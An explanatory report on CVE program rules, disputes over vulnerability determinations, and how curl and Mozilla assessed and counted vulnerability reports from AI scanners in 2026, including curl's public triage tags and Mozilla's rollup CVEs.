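Even people inside the CVE program have had trouble applying the 72-hour deadline. In January the CVE Board (2026), which approves the rules, discussed a disagreement about when the 72 hours began. Its minutes record a clarification that the deadline for assigning an ID starts only once somebody has determined that a vulnerability exists, and they acknowledge that ambiguous language can cause misunderstanding. That reading is hard to apply to the second step above, where 72 hours of silence come before any determination. Version 4.2.0 kept the wording of this rule.

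### What changed in August 2026

The previous version, 4.1.0, which the CVE Program adopted in May 2025, already had the imbalance between a supplier's admission and its denial. It also had the advice to assign in doubtful cases. The changes that affect disagreements are narrower:

| Subject | Version 4.1.0 | Version 4.2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CNA refuses an ID for an unpublished flaw | Requester MUST use the dispute process, whatever the reason | Requester MUST do so only if the CNA determines that no vulnerability exists |
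| Terms attached to requesting an ID | No specific rule | A CNA gives up first refusal if it offers no way to request an ID free of terms that obstruct assignment or publication |
| Insecure default settings | SHOULD count | SHOULD count, but a CNA MAY exempt well-documented, widely known defaults |
| Getting round defences | Evading detection SHOULD NOT count, unless, for example, the product claims to detect that pattern | Also covers defences against exploits, with new exceptions |
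| Assigning an ID to a public flaw | CNAs SHOULD consider coordinating with a Root or CNA of last resort | CNAs SHOULD coordinate with the appropriate CNAs and CNAs of last resort |

The first change began as a GitHub proposal, *Separating vulnerability determination from first refusal*, by Art Manion, a CVE Board member who posts as zmanion. He pointed out that the old rule treated two disagreements alike, one about whether a vulnerability exists and the other about whether to assign an ID and who should do it. If the supplier's CNA agrees that the flaw is a vulnerability but doesn't want to issue an ID, the only disagreement is about the ID.

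Under the adopted text, a requester who is a CNA with appropriate scope MAY then assign the ID without a dispute, or MAY ask a CNA of last resort to assign and publish it. The proposal did not include the second option. It would also have required both the refusing CNA and the requester to follow the dispute guidance when they disagreed about the flaw itself, but the adopted text requires this only of the requester.

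Few research CNAs will have "appropriate scope" over a supplier's own product, because their scope usually excludes products covered by another CNA. The sentence is also ambiguous about whether an independent researcher who isn't a CNA can use the second option. The summary of changes at the end of the rules suggests that such a researcher can, since it describes dispute resolution as unnecessary whenever the parties agree on the determination.

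Under the revision, the wording of a refusal also matters. If the photo library's developers reply that the crash is a vulnerability but too minor for an ID, somebody else may be able to assign one. If they reply that it is not a vulnerability, the researcher has to win a dispute. A project that wants to keep minor flaws out of the catalogue now has a reason to deny that they are vulnerabilities, even when "real but trivial" would be more honest.

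### How a dispute proceeds

Anyone MAY dispute a determination, an assignment or the content of a record (4.6), and CNAs SHOULD first try to resolve the matter with the people involved. The CVE Program (2022) set out the formal procedure in the first version of its dispute policy:

1. The disputing party sends a written rationale to the CNA responsible for the product, preferably with evidence such as test results or the project's security policy.
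2. The CNA acknowledges it within three business days.
3. The CNA consults whoever it needs to, applies the rules and decides within a further five business days. It can ask for more time, but an extension beyond 15 business days lets the other side go to the Root.
4. If the CNA accepts the dispute, it changes the record. If it doesn't, or if the change falls short, the disputing party can escalate.
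5. The Root repeats the process, and after it the Top-Level Root, which oversees a whole branch of the program. MITRE and CISA each run one.
6. The Council of Roots may then take up the case. If it does, its decision is final, and if it declines, the Top-Level Root's decision stands.

A second version replaced this policy on 2 July 2025. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2025), many people had found the process a "black box", and the new policy has streamlined procedures and clearer definitions, including one for the "Adjudicator" of a dispute.

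An unresolved dispute about a published record can end with a "disputed" tag. The record keeps its ID and stays in the catalogue, but the tag must come with an explanation, and members of the program must show both the tag and the explanation when they display the record. Under the 2022 policy, if a dispute was valid but the CNA would not change the record, a CNA of last resort added the tag after all appeals had ended. Some records were published with the tag because the parties agreed that the bug existed but disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability. The policy also said that a patch does not prove a vulnerability existed, which matters when a maintainer fixes a reported crash without comment.

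Rejecting a record goes further than disputing it, since rejection withdraws the record from use. We Speak CVE's *CVE Records States and Tags* describes rejected as a state, like published, and disputed as a tag that may be temporary or last indefinitely. A CNA MAY reject a published record if it concludes that no vulnerability exists, if the record duplicates another, or if the record has the wrong ID. It MUST explain the rejection. Readers have to check that explanation to learn whether a rejected record was a false alarm.

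Both outcomes are rare. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), Tod Beardsley, a CVE Board member, ran a script over the catalogue's change history on 7 January 2026:

| Year in the CVE ID | Records | Rejected before publication | Published, then rejected with no dispute tag | Tagged disputed, then rejected | Still tagged disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 517 | 69 | 17 | 126 |
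| 2024 | 38,912 | 547 | 108 | 82 | 105 |
| 2025 | 40,480 | 1,545 | 85 | 18 | 120 |

Only about one in 300 CVE records from 2025 was tagged as disputed, not counting those whose tag a CNA later removed. CNAs later rejected 13% of the tagged records, compared with 44% for 2024, so the rate at which disputes succeed isn't stable. The count was also done too early to reveal much about late 2025, let alone the surge of AI findings in 2026.

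Beardsley suggests that the numbers are low because most records may be fine, or because disputing one may be so tedious that people bother only when they are really annoyed. The cases below lend some support to the second explanation.

### Two refusals, two outcomes

The developers of curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data, run their own CNA. On 10 February 2026 they received the first challenge to one of its refusals to assign a CVE. Their blog post *a CVE dispute* describes the bug, which was in how curl checks the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A certificate for \*.example.com covers addresses such as shop.example.com. Some builds of curl also wrongly accepted it for ".example.com", with nothing before the dot.

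An attacker could exploit this bug only if the victim's program used an address that the internet's normal naming system doesn't allow. Somebody would have to add that address to the victim's machine by hand, and the attacker would then have to run an impostor site with a matching certificate. The developers had fixed the bug on 8 December 2025 and judged the risk "lower than LOW", their phrase for problems too unlikely to deserve a CVE ID. They also argued that each CVE record creates work for security teams everywhere, because curl's library has roughly thirty billion installations.

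The reporter appealed to MITRE, which contacted the developers in February, on 28 May and on 15 June. Each time, the developers sent much the same answer with a link to the same public discussion. On 24 June, 134 days after the dispute reached curl, MITRE's Top-Level Root upheld the refusal and called its decision final.

In its letter, MITRE quoted a narrower reason than those the blog post emphasizes: the attack requires "a local attacker with privileges present". This is the familiar argument that such an attacker gains little they did not already have. MITRE did not endorse in the letter the claim that a CNA may withhold an ID because a record would burden everyone else, and the definition of a vulnerability has no exception for such a burden. The case is good evidence that a supplier's refusal can be upheld on review, but weaker evidence that a project can set its own threshold. The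 post does not explain how the reporter found the bug.

In January, the CVE Board discussed a dispute over an issue that a vendor's CNA did not regard as a vulnerability. A second CNA challenged that position on behalf of a researcher. MITRE's Top-Level Root put the two CNAs in touch, the vendor asked for more time, and the second CNA eventually published a record. The minutes do not name the companies, describe the flaw or give a technical reason for the outcome. Board members broadly agreed that documenting determinations and the reasoning behind them would prevent similar trouble. They also complained that coordination relies on email threads across several organisations, which makes a case's status hard to follow.

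### Objections after publication

Maintainers more often have to contest a record that already exists. In autumn 2025, VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CNA, assigned three CVE IDs to flaws in dnsmasq, a small network server. It assigned four more to flaws in Kamailio, a server for internet telephony. Manion asked VulDB to mark the dnsmasq records as disputed, but VulDB went further and rejected those records.

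Kamailio's developers had received a notification but took it for spam. Johansson (2025), writing on behalf of the project in *Questionable CVE's reported against dnsmasq*, explained that the message was vague, did not name Kamailio and came from an unfamiliar mail server. The evidence was on a site the developers did not trust, and they could not download the configuration files needed to reproduce the problem. A CNA can thus try to notify maintainers without giving them a real chance to answer. Nobody in the exchange attributes these flaws to AI, but a project that receives dozens of machine-written reports will be even quicker to discard such a message.

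Under its own policy, VulDB flags an entry as disputed and adds the objector's statement if the objection is reasonable. If the entry is entirely wrong, VulDB withdraws it and rejects the CVE ID. In the same email thread, Pedro Sampaio of Red Hat argued that the flag helps little, because disputes "have no nuance", often stay open permanently and leave most users unable to set priorities. By contrast, *CVE Record Disputes Explained*, an episode of the program's podcast We Speak CVE, discusses why it is healthy for some disputes to remain visible. That is true for someone with time to read the explanation, but a company whose scanner lists a thousand CVE IDs may never see it.

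The controversy over "ip", a package that helps JavaScript programs handle network addresses, began with CVE-2023-42282, a critical-severity record for a bug in how the package distinguishes public addresses from private ones. According to JFrog's *Vulnerability or Not a Vulnerability?* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells security tools, the maintainer called the security impact "rather dubious" and asked for the record to be disputed. He argued that programs normally get these addresses from the operating system, so an attacker could rarely supply one. Other developers described situations where an attacker could. For example, a website might use the package's check to stop visitors from making it fetch pages from the owner's internal network.

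The maintainer had a fair point about severity, but the users had the better case that the bug was a vulnerability, because they could reasonably expect a function that reports whether an address is public to be right, and some programs relied on it for protection. Inspecting the package alone could not have settled this, since the evidence was in other people's software. The argument over the label led the maintainer to archive the project, so users lost the person best placed to fix the code.

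In *Vibe Security Researchers* (2026), the maintainer of Little CMS, a library that converts colours between devices, complains about people who point an AI agent at popular projects and publish whatever it flags. The main example is CVE-2026-41254, in which a malicious colour profile makes the library read a few bytes beyond the end of its data. The maintainer says the flaw was impossible to exploit and that the person who publicised it had copied it from a fix already in the project's code.

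Neither objection would invalidate the record under the rules. CNAs SHOULD assign IDs whether or not a fix exists, and people running an older release still need to know about the flaw. The maintainer also concedes that the bad profile made some programs stop with an error. Colour profiles are embedded in image files, so a bad one could make a service that processes strangers' pictures less available to other users. The maintainer doesn't mind the record and says that transparency is good, but complains about the stream of increasingly alarming reports that followed it, which a disputed tag would not stop.

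To find out whether anyone was checking those reports, the maintainer added a comment to harmless code saying that it could overflow. It couldn't, because another part of the program had already checked the data. Within days, new "high importance" reports arrived about the imaginary flaw, with no analysis and no steps to reproduce it. These were false positives, unlike the real out-of-bounds read. The maintainer believes the reports were AI-generated but does not say how many there were. Running the code would have shown that the comment was false, although a warning from a project's own maintainer is a reasonable cause for suspicion. Most of the senders did not reply when the maintainer wrote back.

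## A worked case: curl's verdicts on AI reports in 2026

The developers of curl keep count of the bad reports they receive, whereas the maintainer of Little CMS gave no figure. Under curl's disclosure policy, they publish every vulnerability report once they have dealt with it, including rejected ones. Daniel Stenberg, the project's founder and lead developer, writes about the results on his blog. Anyone can therefore compare what AI systems claimed about curl in 2026 with what the maintainers decided.

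By early summer, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026), curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and the reports were better than ever. A maintainer can often dismiss an invented flaw in minutes, but a detailed report of a real defect may take hours because the maintainer has to work out whether the defect matters.

### The May scan

Anthropic offered open-source projects access to Claude Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed up but never received access, so someone who already had it ran the scan for him. The report reached curl on 6 May. It covered about 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities".

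"Confirmed" here meant that the model had looked at the code twice. Copies of the model read files in parallel, and the main session then checked each candidate against the source before recording it. The second check can catch a misreading of the code, but it doesn't determine what curl guarantees its users.

The curl security team spent some hours on the five findings. It accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and called another just a bug. The other three described shortcomings that curl's documentation for programmers already mentions, and Stenberg counts them as false positives. The behaviour was real, but the project had told programmers to expect it, so by curl's rules it was not a defect.

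The same report listed about twenty bugs that the model had not classified as vulnerabilities, and hardly any were false positives. So the model was much more accurate at identifying bugs than at identifying vulnerabilities.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* (2026) reports that others in the industry saw the result more as a sign of how robust curl is. Three other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the preceding eight to ten months, which had removed many of the easier flaws.

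On 24 August Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE, the security firm from the previous section, then ran its own system on curl and found more flaws. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) quotes Stenberg's tally from the next day, which had 29 reports from AISLE and none from Mythos. AISLE has an interest in the comparison, but curl assigns its own CVE IDs, so the six in the title reflect the maintainers' verdict as well as the firm's.

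### A high-severity flaw in September

On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a much more serious problem, found with a new service called OSS Scanner that uses the company's models to search open-source code. The curl team confirmed it within hours. The flaw, CVE-2026-92392, was the first in curl to be rated high severity since October 2023.

It concerns HTTP/2, a version of the web's main protocol that can carry several transfers over one connection. curl keeps a record of each transfer in memory. If a malicious server broke off an upload in a particular way, curl could later use a record it had already discarded. By then the server might have filled that memory with its own data, which in the worst case could make curl run an attacker's code.

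The team rated the flaw "high" rather than "critical" because a successful attack requires several conditions. The victim has to be uploading a file of roughly the right size to the attacker's server, and the attacker needs to know the victim's type of processor. The attack also depends on how memory is arranged, which differs between Linux distributions and between applications. An attempt would most likely just crash the program.

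The developers brought the next release forward by two weeks and shipped the fix on 14 October, along with fixes for 23 other vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026* that he had expected half the audience to find the rating too high and the other half too low, but the response was "mostly silence".

This flaw meets most of the criteria that maintainers use to judge whether something is a vulnerability. curl uses HTTP/2 by default when the server supports it, the attacker runs the server, and a successful attack gives the attacker something they didn't already have. The user only has to upload a file to that server. Tong also supplied a packaged demonstration that the team could run, which made the report hard to dispute.

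### Assessment in public

A year earlier, curl had handled all such reports in private. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes a team of seven maintainers who received three or four reports a week through HackerOne, a website for submitting vulnerability reports. Only the maintainers and the reporter could see a report while the maintainers worked on it. In October 2026, about ten reports were arriving each day, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

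The team decided that from 26 October it would handle low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in curl's public GitHub issue tracker. Reports of high or critical flaws still go to HackerOne and stay private until a fix is out. Stenberg (2026) says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the flood of reports was the only reason for the change, and that the main maintainers were close to their limit. The project had tried taking reports on GitHub before, after it stopped paying for them in January, but Stenberg called the switch to GitHub a mistake and reversed it on 1 March.

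Four tags show where a report stands, as Stenberg explained in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026):

- `vuln:ASSESS` marks a possible vulnerability that the team has not yet ruled on.
- `vuln:NONE` means that the team sees no security risk, or one too small to count as low severity. The issue becomes just a bug.
- `vuln:LOW` marks a confirmed vulnerability of low severity.
- `vuln:MEDIUM` marks a confirmed vulnerability of medium severity.

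Anyone can comment while the team is assessing a report and object to the verdict afterwards. The team may reassess if the argument is "reasonable and convincing". Confirmed vulnerabilities get a CVE ID and an advisory, which the developers also draft in public. The full CVE record appears only when curl releases the fix, perhaps several weeks later.

Attackers can also read the tracker, and Stenberg acknowledges that this gives them slightly longer to exploit a flaw. He sees no way to avoid this, which is why the team still handles high and critical flaws in private. He isn't worried that someone will post a serious flaw publicly by mistake, because researchers almost never understate their findings. CVE-2026-92392 suggests how it could still happen, since a less thorough researcher might have found only the crash, rated it medium and posted it publicly.

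Publishing everything doesn't reduce the number of decisions, so the team also discussed dismissing all low-severity reports. It decided against this because of the CVE Program's appeals process. If curl refuses to assign an ID to a real vulnerability, Stenberg argues, "someone else will do it", and the developers will have to deal with the flaw anyway.

He is right that a CNA cannot simply dismiss a category of real vulnerabilities. But an appeal is slow and can fail, as the reporter of curl's certificate bug found. The wording of a refusal also matters under the August rules. The `vuln:NONE` tag covers both flaws with no security risk and flaws with a tiny one, so a reporter can't tell from the tag alone whether curl is denying that a vulnerability exists.

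### Forty-five reports in one email

The September finding persuaded Stenberg that curl should join OSS Scanner, as he wrote in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*. Anthropic normally has people review a finding before it goes to a maintainer, and describes this review as its bottleneck in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Projects that enrol get findings without this review, so they receive reports sooner, according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, but have to do the sorting themselves.

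Early on 5 November, the curl developers received an automated email reporting "45 security vulnerabilities". The scanner rated one as medium severity and the other 44 as low. It labelled another 23 findings as ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities.

Stenberg turned the 45 reports into separate public issues over several days, to spare the team a single enormous pile. By 14 November the developers had reached most of their verdicts, and on 18 November Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published the totals. They look very different from those of the May scan:

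| Maintainers' verdict | Mythos scan, May | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 1 (20%) | 5 (11%) |
| Just a bug | 1 (20%) | 36 (80%) |
| Not a bug | 3 (60%) | 3 (7%) |
| Completely wrong | 0 | 1 (2%) |
| **Total reported as vulnerabilities** | **5** | **45** |

Of the 45 November findings, 41 (91%) described real problems, counting both vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs. Five (11%) were vulnerabilities by curl's standard, including the finding that the scanner had rated medium. In May, two of the five findings had described real problems, and one of those two was a vulnerability. Because there were only five findings in May, one different verdict could have changed either percentage by 20 points, so the fall in the share of vulnerabilities from 20% to 11% means very little. The rise in real problems from two in five to 41 in 45 is harder to attribute to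 chance, though the two scans also differed in method and in the state of the code.

The finding that was completely wrong described curl's correct behaviour as a flaw. Its recommended change, if merged without checking, would have created the vulnerability the finding warned about. A test program can show what curl does in a given situation, but someone still has to know which behaviour is safe.

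Many of the other suggested patches were more useful. A few were almost exactly right, but more often a developer had to work through an overly long report and write the fix. When Stenberg published the results, eleven of the reported bugs still needed attention.

The disagreement was mostly about one step on the severity scale. The scanner rated nearly all of its findings low, and curl decided that 36 of those were not vulnerabilities. Stenberg calls the reports high in quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". By comparison, he says, about 43% on average of the other vulnerability reports that curl received earlier in the year turned out to be just bugs. More than 11% of those reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, but he doesn't give the exact figure.

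Eagerness explains only part of the difference between 43% and 80%. If more than 11% of the earlier reports were vulnerabilities and 43% were just bugs, up to 46% were neither, compared with 9% of the scanner's. The scanner's share of "just bugs" is therefore higher partly because a smaller share of its reports described no bug at all.

No individual researcher was waiting for credit on these 45 issues, either. Stenberg had filed them himself, and Anthropic's general policy is to defer to maintainers on severity. The reporter of the certificate bug took curl's refusal to MITRE, but nobody behind an automated email has the same personal reason to appeal.

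### A moving standard

The 11% depends on curl's standard as well as on the scanner, and curl was raising its requirements for low severity at the time. Issues that seem "too ridiculous or unlikely" now get `vuln:NONE` more often. On 20 October, about two weeks before the scanner's email arrived, Stenberg had announced that he would refuse more reports of flaws that do not hurt users. The team applied the new standard to the scanner's batch, but had not introduced it in response to that batch.

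Nobody has published how the 45 findings would have been classified under the old standard. If the team had accepted nine of the 36 ordinary bugs as low-severity vulnerabilities, 31% of the findings would have counted as vulnerabilities instead of 11%. The 91% share of real problems is less sensitive to the change, since moving a finding between "low" and "just a bug" doesn't change the number of real problems.

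curl's written definition of low severity makes the new line hard to locate. It covers security problems that are "truly hard or unlikely to exploit or trigger", for instance because they need unusual timing or rarely used options. An unlikely problem can thus be a low-severity vulnerability or, if it is unlikely enough, just a bug. The developers often compare a new report with recent cases to decide, which helps keep verdicts consistent over a few weeks but also lets the standard drift over a year.

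Stenberg mainly complains about AI systems that try endless combinations of curl's options until something unexpected happens. Often no real program would use that combination, or the fault would appear every time, so any programmer who tried it would notice at once. He also observes that users had never run into most of the bugs the scanner found.

That last observation is weak evidence about security. Users would not normally run into CVE-2026-92392 either, because it takes a hostile server to trigger it. It matters more who can create the unusual conditions. An attacker who runs a server can choose what it sends, but usually can't choose the options a programmer sets in someone else's application. There is a much stronger case for calling a flaw "just a bug" if it depends on a bizarre choice by that programmer.

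Even then, the maintainers have to guess what programmers do. In *a CVE dispute*, Stenberg said that the team rates flaws from curl's own point of view because "we don't know how users use curl". That is hard to reconcile with rejecting a report on the ground that nobody uses curl that way. Curl has so many installations that someone may well be using even a very odd combination of options. A CVE record creates work for security teams, which is a fair reason to rank such a flaw last, but does not show that the flaw is harmless.

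The verdict on a minor flaw makes little practical difference to most users, since the curl developers try to fix every bug they know of. It matters more to anyone who stays on an older version. The project maintains three older branches, and according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*, their releases include fixes for all public vulnerabilities. Users of these branches can't count on getting the fix for a flaw tagged `vuln:NONE`. If their application relies on unusual options, the public issue is worth reading to see why the team thought the problem unlikely.

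The label also determines how soon the developers look at a report. They assessed all 45 claimed vulnerabilities within two weeks, but had not yet analysed the 23 ordinary bugs from the same email. In September AISLE had sent curl 160 problems that it said were not vulnerabilities. As Stenberg described in *[Daniel's week] September 25, 2026*, the developers agreed that most were genuine and chose which to fix, in any order and with no deadline. If OSS Scanner had labelled its 36 ordinary bugs that way, the team could have done the same with them.

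AISLE's vulnerability claims have also held up well. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credits the firm with 35 published CVEs in about a year, more than any other group or person has found in curl. He also mentions the "team of skilled humans" behind its tools, a role that curl's own maintainers filled in the November arrangement with Anthropic.

The public tracker has made it easier for curl's developers to decide that a report is not a vulnerability. Under the old system, they had to move a report that turned out to be an ordinary bug from HackerOne to GitHub. Now they only change a tag, which Stenberg, in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*, calls "friction free". They confirmed none of the eight new reports that week. Outsiders can also check these decisions more easily, if they have time to read them.

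Anthropic says it built OSS Scanner for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of high and critical flaws. curl dealt with its one high-severity flaw promptly, but its maintainers had described themselves as overloaded weeks before the first batch arrived. Stenberg wrote in November that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. In the first week of December the scanner sent 25 more, all rated low. The team put off the new batch until after a release due the following Wednesday, which had 19 CVEs to be published alongside it.

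## How bugs are split or grouped when they are counted

The curl developers gave each of the scanner's 45 findings its own public issue and verdict, so each finding counted once. Other projects count differently. When a release fixes a hundred vulnerabilities, one project may publish a hundred CVE records and another may publish three, so a ranking of projects by CVE total partly reflects how they file those records.

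### One flaw or two?

The CVE Program's test is whether flaws are *independently fixable*, which roughly means that developers can repair one without repairing the other. Under the program's rules, CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) SHOULD consider this when deciding whether vulnerabilities are separate (4.1.9) and SHOULD give independently fixable ones different IDs (4.2.11).

Suppose the photo-catalogue program reserves memory for its pictures before loading them. Each picture's entry takes 64 bytes, so the program multiplies the picture count in the file's header by 64. It stores the result as a 32-bit number, which wraps round to zero after 4,294,967,295. An attacker sets that count to 67,108,865. The correct result is 4,294,967,360, but the program gets 64 and reserves room for one picture. When it loads the second, it writes past the end of the reserved memory.

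A reviewer could list both a multiplication that wraps round (an integer overflow) and a write outside the reserved memory (a buffer overflow) in the same code. If the second happens only when the first does, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) SHOULD treat them as one vulnerability (4.1.10), even if a model reports them as two findings. A CNA MUST NOT give a separate ID to a flaw that is fully interdependent with another (4.2.15).

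Suppose the program also copies each picture's title into a 256-byte buffer without checking the title's length. This is another buffer overflow, perhaps only a few lines away, but correcting the multiplication wouldn't fix it. It should get its own ID, even if one patch fixes both flaws.

A few more rules cover unclear cases and flaws that affect several products:

- If a CNA isn't sure whether two issues are independently fixable, it SHOULD assign one ID (4.2.12).
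- If ten photo programs contain the same copied parser, they MUST share one ID for its flaw. If each has its own code, or the CNA can't tell, they SHOULD get different IDs (4.2.13).
- If the programs go wrong in following the same file format, each faulty program MUST get its own ID, provided there is a safe way to follow the format. If there is no safe way, one ID MUST cover them all (4.2.14).

The rule on copied code could matter a lot for AI scans. A model that searches a thousand projects may flag the same copied function in fifty of them, and all fifty findings would share one ID.

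Within a single product, a CNA is forbidden to split one flaw into two IDs, but is only advised not to put separate flaws under one ID. The CVE Program also lets CNAs decide for themselves how to interpret "independently fixable", and lets them merge or split IDs later. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the Linux kernel developers use this freedom in opposite ways.

### Firefox: 316 bugs in three records

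On 21 April 2026, the Firefox team announced in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The security advisory for the release, which Mozilla (2026) published the same day, has 43 entries, and only three credit people "using Claude from Anthropic".

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, a longer account by three of its engineers, explains that the three credited flaws are separate from the 271. Anthropic's researchers had sent them in a couple of months earlier, and Mozilla gave each its own ID, as it normally does for outside reports. The figures therefore don't mean that Mozilla looked into 271 claims and upheld three.

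Mozilla staff ran the Mythos scan, and Mozilla groups the bugs its staff find into *rollup CVEs*, single records that each cover many separately fixed bugs. Firefox 150 has three, covering 55, 154 and 107 bugs. The total of 316 is higher than the 271 bugs from the Mythos scan because staff also find bugs by fuzzing, by reading code and with other AI models. None of the three entries mentions Claude.

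Mozilla's account seems to swap two of the bug counts. It gives 154 bugs to CVE-2026-6784 and 55 to CVE-2026-6785. But the CVE Program's official record for CVE-2026-6784, *Memory safety bugs fixed in Firefox 150 and Thunderbird 150* (2026), links to 53 bugs, and Exploit Intel's copy of the other record, *CVE-2026-6785*, links to 154. The count may have dropped from 55 to 53 because Mozilla later gave two of the bugs their own IDs, since the advisory has two entries with out-of-sequence numbers credited to Mozilla's fuzzing team.

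The bugs inside a rollup are clearly separate flaws. CVE-2026-6785 covers a 20-year-old mistake in the code that transforms XML documents and another in the browser's colour picker, and fixing one does not fix the other. Mozilla is going against the recommendation in rule 4.2.11 that each flaw have its own ID, but grouping them is not prohibited. Mozilla points out that some browser makers create no CVE IDs for bugs they find themselves.

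Mozilla groups the bugs by which supported versions contain them. The bugs in CVE-2026-6784 were in the current version, while those in CVE-2026-6785 were also in two older versions that Mozilla still maintains for organisations that upgrade slowly. Administrators can therefore tell which installations need updating. But a single description and severity score cover 154 different bugs, and nobody can use the CVE ID to refer to a particular one.

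The practice has continued. Mozilla's (2026) advisory for Firefox 154, published in August, has four rollups, now titled "Internally found bugs" instead of "Memory safety bugs". It also gives a few of the fuzzing team's discoveries their own entries, so staff discoveries don't always end up in a rollup.

An earlier scan shows how much the finder's employer affects the count. At the start of 2026, Anthropic used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to search Firefox and sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* counts 22 security-sensitive bugs, 14 of them high severity, and 90 others. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) describes the 90 as problems such as crashes and logic errors with no security impact.

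Because those reports came from outside, the 22 security bugs produced 22 CVE IDs. Mozilla's own scan with Mythos found about twelve times as many security bugs but added at most three CVE IDs. Counting by CVE IDs therefore makes the older model look at least seven times as productive as Mythos. The two scans can't be compared by accuracy, because the older model's total of 112 includes ordinary bugs and the Mythos total of 271 doesn't.

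### Does 271 mean 271 usable attacks?

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the bug. A moderate bug would be rated high if it didn't require the victim to do something unusual and complicated. Low-rated bugs are annoying "but far from causing user harm", for example a crash that an attacker can't exploit.

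Many people took the number to mean something more alarming. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) is a typical headline. A *zero-day* is usually a flaw that attackers can use before a fix exists, and Mozilla had used the term in the title of its own announcement. Critics argued that a bug should count as a vulnerability only if somebody has shown that an attacker can exploit it. In their view, Mythos had found 271 valid bugs, which was impressive, but the announcement should not have suggested 271 working attacks.

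Mozilla doesn't claim that all 271 bugs were exploitable, and its engineers generally don't build exploits to find out. They rate a bug high if AddressSanitizer reports certain kinds of memory error, and assume that an attacker could exploit any such error with enough effort. An engineer on Firefox's JavaScript engine said in an online discussion of the figures that the 271 were certainly not all exploitable. The engineer added that once a bug looks as if it might be exploitable, the team fixes it and moves on, as it had done for years.

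This is a sensible policy for a browser maker, because proving that a bug is harmless can take longer than fixing it, and wrongly judging it harmless leaves users exposed. Mozilla would rather spend the time looking for more bugs. But the total therefore includes an unknown number of flaws that no attacker could have used.

A single exploitable bug is rarely enough for a complete attack on Firefox. The browser runs each website in a sandboxed process, so an attacker usually needs one bug to take over that process and another to escape the sandbox. Some of the bugs Mythos found are sandbox escapes. To demonstrate them, the model may alter Firefox's code inside the sandboxed process, to imitate an attacker who has already taken it over. Mozilla counts these bugs, though each is only one part of an attack, because the sandbox is supposed to contain such an attacker.

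The critics also pointed to the wording "some of these bugs showed evidence of memory corruption", which appears in each of the advisory's rollups and seems to imply that most did not. A Mozilla engineer replied that the wording is standard and long predates Mythos, and that nearly all the Mythos bugs did show such evidence.

Mozilla's best reply is that it counted earlier bugs in the same way. Its monthly total of security fixes was usually between 20 and 30 in 2025, rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, and reached 423 in April:

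| Source of the bugs fixed in April 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos scan, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Mythos, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods | About 37 |

The last three figures come from Mozilla's statement that the remaining 111 bugs split roughly into thirds. If the team labels bugs too generously, it also did so in 2025, so generous labelling can't explain a rise of more than tenfold.

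That answers doubts about the increase, but it doesn't show how many of the 271 bugs an attacker could have used, because nobody has measured that for the earlier bugs either. Mozilla also weakened its case in the original announcement by writing that "just one such bug would have been red-alert in 2025". That may be true of the worst bugs Mythos found, but it can't be true of the typical one, because by Mozilla's own count the team was fixing 20 to 30 security bugs a month that year.

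### Linux: an ID for almost any fix

The Linux kernel developers began assigning their own CVE IDs in February 2024, when Greg KH and two colleagues proposed a text describing the process. As fixes go into the stable versions of the kernel, which most users run, the CVE team assigns IDs to those that might matter for security.

According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel's CVE team is "overly cautious" and assigns CVE numbers "to any bugfix that they identify". The team reasons that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable because the kernel controls the whole machine, and that often nobody can tell whether a bug is exploitable when it is fixed. A team member added on LWN, a news site that covers Linux development, that a flaw attackers can't reach on one system may be easy to exploit on another, and that a minor flaw may become one step in a longer attack.

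People choose which fixes get an ID, although the documentation describes the assignment as automatic, so "any bugfix" is an exaggeration. For the first full kernel release under the new system, the three team members read and voted on every patch, and those with three votes in favour got an ID.

The policy is still much broader than the kernel's threat model, so a reporter may hear that a bug is not a security matter and later see its fix get a CVE ID.

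Because of the policy, the kernel project went from issuing no CVE IDs itself to being the third-largest issuer in 2024 and the largest in 2025 (LWN, 2025). In the first half of 2026 it had 2,308 CVEs, or about 13 a day, compared with 1,752 for Google and 843 for Microsoft, according to Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That's a Good Thing* (2026). In that article, Greg KH (Greg Kroah-Hartman) argues that the figures reflect responsible reporting rather than poor security.

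He is right that the ranking is weak evidence of which software is safest. If Mozilla's staff grouped kernel bugs the way they group their own, they would combine many of those 2,308 records into a few rollups.

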